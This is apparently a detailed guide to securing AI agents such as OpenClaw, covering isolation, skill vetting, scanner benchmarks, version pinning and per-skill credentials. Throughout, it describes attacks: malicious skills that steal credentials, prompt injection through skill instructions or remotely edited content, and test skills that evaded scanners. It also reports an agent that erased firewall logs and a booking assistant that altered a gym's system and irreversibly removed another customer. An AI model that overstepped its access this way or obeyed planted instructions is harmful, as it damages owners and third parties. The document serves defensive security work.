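A company can share an agent safely under this model if everyone using it belongs to the same trusted group and uses it only for business. OpenClaw advises such companies to give the agent a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, and its own operating-system account, browser profile and online accounts. Nobody should sign it into a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager.

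The trust model separates groups of people, so it does little to separate one skill from another. OpenClaw treats prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attack gets past a policy, a login check or the sandbox. Owners therefore shouldn't expect a patch to stop skills from misleading an agent.

The earlier plan to split the assistant into three agents works properly only if each agent has its own Gateway, because unsandboxed agents that share a Gateway can by default read each other's conversations and send each other messages.

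### Official guidance since May 2026

On May 1, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the joint guidance that contains the procurement scenario described earlier.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Each agent should have its own identity and use temporary credentials that expire when the job is done. It shouldn't be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record its actions. In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write across the file system, so when a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both.

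The agencies recommend keeping a register of trusted third-party components and restricting agents to approved versions. They warn that attackers publish tools under the same or similar names as legitimate ones, which is how the Paperclip and ponytail fakes worked.

The strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out most of the example assistant's work, because it involves company mail, invoices and code. The weather skill and web research on public topics would still be allowed.

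It can be hard to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals after ABC News reported on an AI assistant that booked gym classes and had altered the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Most people would have called booking a gym class low-risk. The harm came from what the agent could do in the booking system, so an owner should consider that access as well as the request.

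The NCSC issued interim advice later that month, which Mascellino (2026) reported on August 20 in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is more flexible than the May guidance, which the NCSC had helped to write. The NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, then match the controls to the possible damage. According to Turner, the NCSC includes API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions in that damage. It also recommends running agents in a sandbox at all times, and suggests starting experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch. The NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace this advice.

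### Is an agent without real accounts still useful?

People install assistants to deal with their own mail, files and calendars, so an isolated agent with empty accounts may seem pointless. IMDA partly accepts this objection, saying that an assistant needs autonomy and broad access to be helpful, but that both increase the risk. It argues that owners should make this trade-off deliberately instead of accepting the default settings.

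The example gives a rough idea of how much dedicated accounts would limit an assistant, since ten of its 12 skills could work much as before. The assistant can schedule meetings from its own address using a shared calendar, file the invoices that the owner forwards, search a shared folder, and review code through its own account on the code host. The daily summary already uses a bot's identity in the team chat, and the PDF and weather skills need no account.

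The assistant could choose a flight, but the owner would have to pay for it. It couldn't sort the inbox, because it would never see the real one. The many people who want an assistant mainly for inbox sorting could use the mail provider's own filters instead, or connect the real mailbox with fewer permissions and accept the remaining risk.

The objection is stronger against the other part of Microsoft's advice, to use only non-sensitive data. Invoices and private code are sensitive whichever account the assistant uses to read them. Dedicated accounts limit what an attacker can take over, but owners who want useful work from the assistant still have to decide which documents they are willing to risk having stolen.

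### The case for not deploying

Microsoft concludes that for most environments the right decision about OpenClaw "may be not to deploy it". OpenClaw has changed a lot since February, but its default settings are still permissive. IMDA reports that by late April a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. The total is a poor measure of how safe the current version is, because the developers have fixed many of these vulnerabilities and popular projects attract more scrutiny. But with so many vulnerabilities reported, an owner who doesn't install updates promptly shouldn't run OpenClaw.

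The NCSC has a more practical test, which Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. An agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. A small company with nobody to read the logs or rebuild the machine would fail this test even with good isolation.

Some tasks don't need an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. In the example, the cloud provider's monitoring service could alert the owner when a server stops, so the assistant wouldn't need a cloud key.

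In *Agentic Threats* (Muncaster, 2026), Randolph Barr of Cequence Security calls blocking these tools outright "not a scalable strategy" because employees will find ways around it. Diana Kelley of Noma Security suggests that companies sort the installations they find into approved, tolerated with guardrails, and denied, and offer an approved alternative whenever they deny one. Both work for firms that sell security products, and the article includes no figures on how often employees evade bans. But their concern is reasonable, since an employee who installs OpenClaw secretly will probably put it on a work laptop with real accounts and no monitoring. Companies therefore have a reason to offer a safer option, but not necessarily to give every team an agent.

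### Choosing a setup

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends dedicated credentials, an outbound proxy and several narrow agents to organisations but not to individuals. Individuals could reasonably leave out the proxy, which is harder to run at home. But they have as much reason as a company to use dedicated accounts, because a personal mailbox can often be used to reset the passwords to most of a person's other accounts.

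The table combines the official advice with the lessons of the example.

| Use | Where the agent runs | Accounts and data | Outbound traffic | When not to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Spare computer, virtual machine or separate cloud machine | Its own mailbox and browser profile; no banking, health records or password manager | No access to other devices at home; approved services only, where practical | The main task needs full control of the owner's mailbox |
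| One developer's coding agent | Container, virtual machine or cloud session around the whole agent | Access to the current project and test data; no production keys | Model provider, code host and package registries | The task can't be done without production credentials |
| Company assistant | Dedicated virtual machine or device for each group of people who trust each other | A separate identity for each agent; temporary credentials; business accounts only | Proxy that denies by default and keeps logs the agent can't change | The system is critical, or nobody is responsible for monitoring and rebuilding it |

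A cloud session can be the easiest of these for developers to set up. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in isolated virtual machines and keeps the developer's GitHub token outside them, so a script in the session can't copy that token. The developer still has to keep other keys out of the repository, because the session gets a copy of the repository's files.

Package registries are a weak point in the developer's list of approved services. The malicious Nx packages came from npm, which most JavaScript developers have to allow. Outbound limits wouldn't have kept those packages out, but the packages would have had less to steal on a machine without production keys.

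## Checking a skill before installation and at each update

Even when an agent is well isolated, it's better not to install a malicious skill. A review before installation can catch many of them, but the owner has to repeat it whenever a skill changes. Automated scanners are less reliable than a passing result suggests. In one 2026 benchmark, every skill scanner either missed more than half of the malicious skills or flagged at least 15% of the harmless ones.

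### The review in order

The reviewer should download the skill's files without installing them and read them in a text editor. An agent asked to summarise a skill might follow the skill's instructions instead.

1. Find out who publishes the skill. Start from the official website of the product it works with and follow the link to the repository, because a search may lead to a look-alike.
2. Write down in one sentence what the skill claims to do.
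3. List the credentials and network destinations that this purpose requires, then list the ones the skill asks for or uses.
4. Read all the instructions and scripts, including files that SKILL.md mentions only in passing. Reject the skill if it contains a file that nobody can read, such as a compiled program.
5. List everything the skill fetches after installation, including web pages, software packages and further instructions.
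6. If there is an earlier approved version, compare the two and review every difference.

GitHub stars say little about the publisher, because they belong to a whole repository and not to each skill in it.

The fourth step can take the reviewer beyond the skill's folder. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which connects to an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the first installation. The reviewer has to follow the whole chain. Google Cloud warns that instruction files can be a security risk even without exploit code, since they influence which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts. Any line that changes the agent's memory, schedules, settings or approval rules therefore needs a good reason.

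### A harmless skill that asks for too much

Suppose the owner in the example wants a thirteenth skill, an invented one called currency-helper. It claims to convert the total on a foreign invoice into the company's currency. The publisher is a freelance developer with several years of public work, and nothing in the skill is malicious. But the review turns up six requests:

| What the skill asks for | The developer's reason | Does the conversion need it? | The owner's decision |
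|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the mailbox | To find invoices automatically | No, the user can supply the invoice | Delete the instruction |
| Every key in `.env` | The script uses a standard loading routine | No, the exchange-rate service is free and needs no key | Delete the line |
| A connection to an exchange-rate service | To get today's rate | Yes | Allow it |
| A connection to an error-reporting service | To help fix bugs | No | Delete the line |
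| The latest version of a formatting package | To stay up to date | Yes, but one fixed version is enough | Name a version the owner has checked |
| Rounding rules from the developer's website | To correct the rules without a new release | It needs the rules but not the live page | Copy the rules into the skill's folder |

The second and fourth requests are riskier together. The owner's `.env` file holds the token for the code host, so an error report that included the script's environment would send that token to an outside company.

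After these edits, the skill needs no credentials and connects to one network destination. But the owner will have to make the same edits again when the developer releases an update. Someone who doesn't want that work could ask the developer to make the changes or look for a simpler skill.

### How the automated checks work

A static scanner examines a skill's files without running them. It looks for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, and some scanners also trace whether data from a key file could reach a network connection. Antivirus services look for the signatures of known malware. These checks are fast and consistent, but they are poor at detecting malicious instructions written in ordinary prose, because the same request can be worded in many ways. They also can't assess file types they don't support.

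Pattern matching also can't establish whether an action is justified. The security company ESET found that 33% of the skills it analysed communicated over the internet without any checks or limits, 23% executed commands and 18% modified files. Most of this behaviour was safe in the versions it examined, so a scanner that flagged all of it would reject a large share of useful skills.

In a model-based review, a language model reads the instructions and scripts together and judges whether the skill's actions fit its purpose. For example, it could flag a currency converter that opens a mailbox. But the review relies partly on the skill's own description, which may be false.

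Legitimate skills can also be hard to judge. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security research company Trail of Bits, describes Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files. A script in these skills makes the office program LibreOffice load extra compiled code so that it can work in restricted environments. The researchers found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. Cisco's scanner gave the script one low-severity warning from its model and one medium-severity warning from a pattern rule.

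In a sandbox run, the tester runs the skill in a container with fake credentials and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. This reveals what the skill did, regardless of its description, but only under the conditions of that run. An attack triggered by a certain date or a particular program may do nothing during the test. This limitation also affected the survey by Liu and colleagues.

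Some attacks also leave little for a sandbox to record. For example, a skill whose instructions make the agent give biased answers may cause no unusual file access or network traffic.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and took 27 from the scanners' test files. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model, to cover attack types that were rare or absent in the real sample, and kept only those that passed a check in a sandbox. The harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

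The table lists five of the 12 configurations. The first three use language models, and the other two rely on fixed rules or malware signatures.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills from ClawHub caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 92–96% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
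| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

The range for Sentry in the last column is a calculation from its results on individual types of attack.

VirusTotal did far better on the real skills than on the full set because 609 of the 703 real skills installed malware disguised as a program the skill required, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. But it caught only three of the 33 real skills that Guo and colleagues classed as credential theft, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 20, Cisco's scanner 24 and Sentry's 27. Two accounts published 81% of the real sample, so a scanner can score well on it by recognising the work of a few attackers.

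The model-based scanners also missed many attacks of certain kinds. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks carried by code but only 74.8% of those carried by instructions. It caught 35.8% of the skills designed to insert biased or false content into the agent's answers.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the researchers treated the 4,000 popular skills as harmless after they had passed ClawHub's screening. Some of the flagged skills may have had real faults. That screening includes VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's 0.1% false-alarm rate is probably lower than it would be for skills from other sources. The model-based scanners ran on small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better on both measures.

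Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when few skills are malicious. At the 0.49% rate of malicious skills that Chen and colleagues found on SkillsMP, 10,000 skills would include about 49 malicious ones. Sentry's scanner would catch about 48 of these and flag about 2,330 harmless skills, so only one flag in 50 would be correct. An owner who scanned 12 harmless skills could expect it to flag about three. A flag is a good reason to read the skill closely, but it doesn't prove that the publisher is an attacker.

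In a more recent design, the scanner itself compares a skill's behaviour with its purpose. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first uses fixed rules to find security-related behaviour in a skill's files. A small language model then infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need and compares the behaviour with those needs. The model can run on the owner's hardware, so private code doesn't have to go to an outside company.

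Ou and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect scanner would score 1. SkillLite scored 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.966 on a second benchmark, SkillTrustBench. It scored 0.807 on a set whose malicious skills all came from real registries, and that score is probably the best guide to what an owner could expect. Wenbo Guo worked on both SkillLite and MalSkillBench, so the MalSkillBench result isn't fully independent. SkillLite doesn't cover behaviour that appears only when a skill runs.

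### What registries check

ClawHub added four checks after the ClawHavoc campaign, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). It searches code for dangerous patterns, looks for five types of prompt injection in SKILL.md, has a language model assess the skill's description, permissions and instructions, and sends the files to VirusTotal. Tencent considers these checks effective against crude attacks like ClawHavoc. ClawHub also accepts only certain file types and rejects compiled programs and archives, which reduces the amount of content that scanners can't read.

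The directory skills.sh publishes results from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. It lists skills stored in ordinary Git repositories, which can contain any type of file.

An audit result applies only to the version that was audited, so an owner should check that it covers the version they are about to install. For example, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *virustotal-automation* (2026) records that a skill of that name failed on February 16, partly because it told agents to follow plans from a remote server. The developer may have fixed the problem since then, and a skill that passed in February may have become dangerous.

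In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported that its malicious test skills got past ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. The team needed less than an hour to devise and build three of its four skills. Attackers can test a skill against a public scanner as often as they like before publishing it. Benchmarks don't measure this kind of evasion, because the skills in them don't change in response to the scanner.

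The researchers submitted improvements to Cisco's scanner, including fuller analysis of JavaScript and TypeScript code and a strict mode that rejects files the scanner can't examine. They said the changes would have no effect on one of their own test skills. They advise against using public marketplaces at all for agents in sensitive settings.

### When a clean skill changes

A review covers a skill's files only as they were on the day of the review. The Paperclip look-alikes and postmark-mcp both turned malicious when their publishers changed the software. A skill can also become dangerous without any change to its files if it relies on a web page that someone else can edit.

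The security company AIR demonstrated this in a test it reported on June 22, 2026. It published a skill for building web pages whose files contained no malicious code, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people installed it, AIR changed the outside content the skill relied on, and agents followed the new version. AIR designed the change to be harmless, and it only made agents send the user's email address to AIR.

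AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that nobody has independently confirmed this figure and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The basic finding doesn't depend on the number, because the scanners judged only the files in the package. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reported in September that the test skill's file was still available in a public repository.

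AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources, with a total of 6.7 million installations, according to SiliconANGLE. Carelessness can create this danger, because developers often put made-up web addresses in their examples and someone else may later register them. The security company Manifold Security found such addresses leading to scam pages in 349 skills (Ahmed, 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*).

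Publishers can also change after someone has checked them. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. A careful check of one of those publishers a year earlier would have been accurate at the time, but it could not have detected the later takeover.

### Version pinning and private allowlists

Pinning means installing one exact version of a skill and keeping it until someone approves another. The usual way is to specify a Git commit, a saved state of the repository, by its hash. The hash is a 40-character value calculated from the commit's contents and history, so different code should have a different hash. Red Hat warns that without a pin, anyone who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. A malicious commit to that branch would reach everyone who installs the plug-in afterwards.

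Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). Trent advises switching this off if the agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. Doing so also delays fixes for security flaws in a plugin until they are reviewed. Updates to the agent itself shouldn't be delayed this way, because an old version may have known flaws that any skill could exploit.

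A private allowlist is a list of the skills and versions that an organisation permits. It works best when the organisation also keeps its own copy of each skill. Agents then install from the organisation's repository, and a change by the publisher has no effect until someone imports it. Each entry should record the original source, the approved commit, the hash of every file, the credentials and destinations the skill needs, and who approved it and when. Trail of Bits recommends curated collections like this and publishes one. Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their users.

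One person with 12 skills can do much the same with a private Git repository. When an update appears, they can compare it with the approved copy and read only the differences. The malicious change to postmark-mcp was a single added line, which is much easier to notice in a comparison than in the full code.

A pin covers only the files in the pinned version. If currency-helper still read its rounding rules from the developer's website, the developer could change them without changing the hash. This is why the owner copied the rules into the folder. If a skill can't work without a live page, the reviewer has to trust whoever controls that page for as long as the skill stays installed.

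### The Plugin4Shell flaw

On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents didn't properly enforce pins. The agents requested the approved version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it, so anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code and the agent would still treat the pin as intact. With automatic updates on, this could happen without the user doing anything.

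The company called the flaw Plugin4Shell. A marketplace couldn't fully correct it, because the check has to happen inside the agent. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
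| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, since Google is retiring it for most users |

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the fix, so a user who updated only for announced security problems could have skipped that version. Digital Matters also found no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability, for the flaw, so tools that search by CVE number would probably have missed it.

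An owner can guard against this kind of failure by checking the installed files as well as the pin. If the allowlist includes a hash for every file, a short script outside the agent can recalculate the hashes after each installation and report any difference. This works only if the agent cannot change the script or the list.

### How much vetting lowers the risk

The benchmark results give a rough idea of how much scanning reduces the risk. Suppose an owner installs 12 skills picked at random from a registry where 0.49% are malicious. Without a scanner, the chance that at least one is malicious is 5.7%. If the owner replaced any skill a scanner flagged with one that passed, and each scanner did as well as it did on MalSkillBench, the chance would be about 4.5% with VirusTotal, 0.9% with AI-Infra-Guard and 0.1% with Sentry's scanner in full mode.

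The last two figures are close to a best case, since they apply only if attackers haven't tested their skills against the scanner and no skill changes after installation. Trail of Bits and AIR showed that neither condition is safe to assume. A careful human reader should catch some of what a scanner misses, particularly requests that don't fit a skill's purpose, but neither benchmark measured how much.

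Pinning and repeated reviews reduce the risk over time. If vetting prevented four out of five compromises, which is only an assumption, the 11.4% yearly risk to the cloud key in the earlier illustration would fall to about 2.4%, a large improvement for a few hours of work.

Vetting a skill doesn't change what a successful attacker gets. On the original laptop, adding the edited currency-helper raises the number of skill-credential pairs from 96 to 104, even though the skill passed review and needs none of the credentials.

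## Giving each skill only the access it needs

If an agent gave each skill only the credentials its task required, the edited currency-helper would get none. Whether an owner can set this up depends on how the agent gets its credentials. Four arrangements are common: a shared plaintext file, references to a secrets manager, short-lived tokens, and a separate service that makes calls for the agent.

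An agent's daily-summary skill reads the owner's calendar every morning. An attacker now controls the weather skill, which runs on the same agent.

### A shared plaintext file

In the simplest arrangement, the owner saves the calendar credential in a file such as `.env`. The runtime loads the file when it starts, and the daily-summary script uses the credential to call the calendar service. The weather script can copy everything in the file, as can every other program running under the owner's account.

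Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues that better storage can't fix this. Even if an owner encrypted the file, replaced the keys regularly or bought a secrets manager, a hijacked skill would still have the same access as every other skill. In Auth0's view, OpenClaw lacks delegation, a way for the owner to pass on part of their access for a limited time. Auth0 compares skills to web apps before OAuth, when people gave outside apps their actual passwords. It also points to phones, where an app with permission to use the camera still can't read the contacts.

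Auth0 sells a delegation service and says so in the article. But Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, tracing the problem to ambient authority.

Storage matters more than the argument implies. The Paperclip look-alikes searched a fixed list of files, so they would have missed a key that the owner kept only in a vault. Better storage can stop a thief who copies known files, but it doesn't help when a malicious skill gets its access the same way a legitimate one does.

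### SecretRefs

OpenClaw improves how keys are stored by letting a reference, called a SecretRef, replace a key in the configuration. The owner keeps the key in a vault such as 1Password, Bitwarden or HashiCorp Vault, and `openclaw.json` contains only the name of the entry. When the Gateway starts, it runs a command to fetch the key and keeps it in memory for later requests. If the Gateway can't fetch a key that an active feature needs, it doesn't start.

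The vault now holds the long-lived credential, and the Gateway has a working copy. Someone who steals `openclaw.json` or a backup of it gets only the names of the vault entries.

OpenClaw's documentation warns that SecretRefs are "not a process-isolation boundary". They change where a key is stored but don't separate the agent from other files on the machine. If an old plaintext copy of a key is still in a file the agent can read, the agent can open it with its file or shell tools, even though OpenClaw hides the value in its own interface. The documentation treats a migration to SecretRefs as complete only when every supported credential uses a reference, the owner has removed the old copies, and `openclaw secrets audit --check` finds nothing. Any remaining credentials need other protection, such as a container, operating-system isolation or an external credential proxy.

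*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) adds that no sandbox separates a loaded skill from the code that decides which commands may run. Even if an operator sandboxes the agent's tools, a malicious plugin is still loaded into the Gateway's memory, which also holds the fetched keys.

The vault's login is another weak point. In OpenClaw's example for HashiCorp Vault, the command that fetches keys reads the vault's token from an environment variable. An unsandboxed weather script runs under the same account as the Gateway, so it may be able to read that token or run the same command, and then request any key the token covers.

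SecretRefs also don't cover OAuth refresh tokens and other credentials that change while the agent runs. In the example, this excludes the credentials for the mailbox, calendar and cloud files, so the calendar token that the daily summary uses would stay where it was. The cloud computing key belongs to Amazon's tools, and the browser profile isn't a key. SecretRefs could therefore cover at most three of the eight credentials: those for team chat, the code host and search.

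### Short-lived tokens from a token exchange

In the third arrangement, a token service outside the agent keeps the long-lived credential and gives the skill a temporary one. The daily summary would work like this:

1. The owner logs in to the calendar once and approves the connection. The token service keeps the refresh token.
2. When the daily summary starts, its script proves its identity to the token service and asks to read the calendar.
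3. The token service checks the owner's rules for that skill and issues a token that works for 10 minutes.
4. The script sends the token to the calendar service, which checks it and returns the day's events.

The third step can use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard way for a program to trade one token for another that usually grants less access. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents could use this and other existing standards. It is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. One of the six people who wrote it works for Okta, which owns Auth0, so the draft isn't wholly independent support for Auth0's position. The others work for companies including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

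In the token format they describe, the daily summary's token could contain these fields:

| Field | Value for the daily summary | What it's for |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | The owner | Shows whose calendar the agent may read |
| Agent (`client_id`) | The owner's OpenClaw assistant | Distinguishes the agent's calls from the owner's own |
| Skill (a custom field) | `daily-summary` | Ties the token to one skill's grant |
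| Audience (`aud`) | The calendar service | Lets any other service reject the token |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read events | Rules out changing or deleting events |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10 minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen copy works |

The draft's tokens identify a user and an agent but not a skill, so the skill field is an addition. The token service has to fill in this field from something it can verify, such as the identity of the container that runs the script. If the service accepted any name a script sent, the weather script could send `daily-summary` instead of its own.

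Most calendar services would also ignore a custom field, and many accept only tokens they have issued. In that case, the token service first checks the skill's grant, then uses the refresh token to get an ordinary access token from the calendar provider. The provider decides how narrowly that token's access can be limited and how long the token lasts.

The weather skill has no calendar grant, so the token service would refuse its request for a calendar token. If the skill copied the daily summary's token, it could read the calendar for about five minutes on average, compared with 15 days for a key that the owner replaces every 30 days. It couldn't use that token to access the mailbox or the code host.

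A proof-of-possession token is safer still. Whoever uses it must also prove that they have the matching private key, so the token alone is useless to a thief. But as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, having the key doesn't prove that the language model chose the tool for an authorized purpose.

Another option is to put more of the rules inside the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a signed token that names the agent, the person or agent granting access, the target and any constraints on its use. A service could check all of this before acting. But mail and calendar providers would have to accept such tokens, and an owner can't make them.

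### A broker that makes the call

A credential broker is a separate service that holds credentials and either makes authorised calls for an agent or issues it short-lived tokens. Credentials are hardest to copy when the broker makes the calls itself. For example, the daily-summary script asks the broker for today's events without sending any token. The broker identifies the script, checks its grant, calls the calendar service and returns the events. If the weather script makes the same request, the broker refuses.

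This also keeps credentials away from the language model. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model reveal them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the long-lived credential | What the malicious weather skill gets |
|---|---|---|
| Shared plaintext file | Every program under the owner's account | A copy of everything in the file |
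| SecretRefs | The vault, with a copy in the Gateway's memory | Leftover plaintext copies, and possibly the vault's own token |
| Token exchange | The token service | Nothing under its own name; any token it steals works briefly at one service |
| Broker that makes the call | The broker | No token, and only the calls its own grant permits |

The last two rows assume that the weather skill can't pose as another skill or read the files of the token service or broker. They cover only what the weather skill's script can do.

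Auth0's command-line tool for OpenClaw, `auth0-tv`, uses the fourth arrangement but doesn't fully meet the first of those conditions. Auth0's Token Vault service stores the refresh tokens, and the owner connects each account separately. But the sample commands in Auth0's article, such as `auth0-tv gmail search`, specify the service but not the skill making the request. Unless the operator restricts who can run the tool, the weather script could use the same command to search the owner's mail without having access to a token.

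The tool also limits which servers each connection can reach. For example, it sends GitHub requests only to `api.github.com`, so a script can't use it to send a token to an attacker's server. But one of Auth0's examples creates an issue in a GitHub repository, and a malicious script could still post stolen data that way.

Claude Code has a narrower version of this idea that covers only sandboxed shell commands. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user can mask a credential so that these commands can't read it, and a proxy then sends the real value to the hosts the user allows. A malicious command in the sandbox can still use the credential at an allowed host without reading it.

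### Designs from other teams

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that verifies which agent is calling. Each agent has a workload identity, a cryptographic proof of which running program it is. When one agent passes part of a job to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. The broker also checks every tool call independently of the model and logs who delegated access to whom.

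The design allows for an attacker who fully controls an agent. That attacker could use only the agent's narrowed grant, and a stolen token wouldn't work under another identity. The researchers built the broker and tested it against attacks. Because the identities belong to agents, an owner who wanted the same protection between skills would have to run each skill as a separate agent.

*SkillGuard* (2026) limits individual skills and takes its main idea from Android's app permissions. Each skill has a manifest that declares the permissions it needs. SkillGuard turns these into grants for the current task, and a separate enforcement engine checks each action against the grants. An ordinary SKILL.md also has a manifest, but no such engine enforces it.

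A company called Project Navi proposed a three-container design for coding agents. One container runs the untrusted agent, another runs the broker, and the third has the privileges to carry out approved actions. An attacker who took over the agent's container would still have to get a request past the broker.

All three designs enforce the limits outside the agent, which supports Auth0's diagnosis without depending on its product. Agent software in general was well behind these designs in March, when *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that it still handled secrets ad hoc, with no standard practices for protecting them.

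### What MCP requires of tokens

Many agents reach outside services through MCP. Its current authorization rules, dated July 28, 2026, mainly prevent one server from using a token meant for another. When an agent requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for, so that other servers can identify and reject tokens not meant for them.

An MCP server also can't pass the agent's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to get a separate token for calls to outside APIs. If the owner connected the assistant to a malicious weather server, the token that server received would therefore be useless at the calendar's MCP server.

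The July revision tightened the rules for the credentials that identify the client application. Clients must store these credentials separately for each authorization server and never use one server's credentials with another (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in the revision and says they clarify established OAuth practice without adding new concepts.

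The rules leave several important decisions to developers and operators:

- Authorization is optional, and local servers that use the standard transport fall outside these rules.
- Short-lived access tokens are recommended, but the specification sets no maximum lifetime.
- If a server doesn't say which scopes a request needs, the client should request every scope on the server's list of supported ones. According to Model Context Protocol, that list should be minimal, but a developer may simply list everything.

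The authorization rules also don't distinguish between skills. They cover the connection between a client and a server, so if the daily-summary and weather skills both use the runtime's connection to the calendar, the server receives the same token from both.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* similarly concludes that the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation, audit or authorization of individual requests. Tigera sells security software, but anyone can check this list against the published specification.

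A correct token also doesn't show what the server will do with a request. Bhardwaj points out that MCP servers declare their tools' inputs and outputs, but not the capabilities they use. A server described as searching files could also run shell commands, and the protocol wouldn't detect it.

### Agent identity at NIST and the IETF

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list candidate standards including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities. They also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, which is the hardest question in the document for someone with 12 skills.

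*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of them and accepts further comments on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre plans to build and document working examples for businesses first, and may cover personal agents later.

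NIST's *Back to the Future* advises against giving agents a person's own credentials or long-lived keys. It notes that consumer agents are harder to manage than company ones, because when someone shares a login with an agent, a business often can't tell the two apart. It expects people to keep sharing logins unless the secure method is also the easy one.

An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September a new draft had replaced it. The July version requires each agent to have exactly one identifier. That helps a service tell the assistant from its owner, but not the weather skill from the daily summary. An operator could give each skill's container its own identity and treat it as a separate agent, but this would take considerably more work than installing a skill.

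During the review of the draft, Bu (2026) recommended on the working group's mailing list distinguishing the part of an agent that uses credentials from the part that plans its actions. This could help because the part that uses credentials can still enforce its own, narrower rules if prompt injection misleads the planner.

In the January talk *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) called identity and trust models for agents "emerging but immature". In one example from the talk, a coding agent's powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public, which the leaked token allows. A token that worked only for the first agent would prevent this.

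### From 96 pairs to 14

With per-skill grants, the assistant in the example would have only the 14 skill-credential pairs it needs, compared with 96 on the original laptop. The PDF and weather skills would have no credentials, six skills would have one each and four would have two each, for an average of about 1.2 per skill instead of 8. Adding the edited currency-helper would leave the total at 14.

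The grants would make a leak only slightly less likely. With the same assumed 1% yearly risk per skill, the chance of any skill exposing a credential in a year would fall from 11.4% to 9.6%, because ten of the 12 skills would still have access to at least one. But each compromise would expose far fewer credentials, so the expected number exposed in a year would fall from about 0.91 to 0.14, not counting other accounts that an attacker could open with them.

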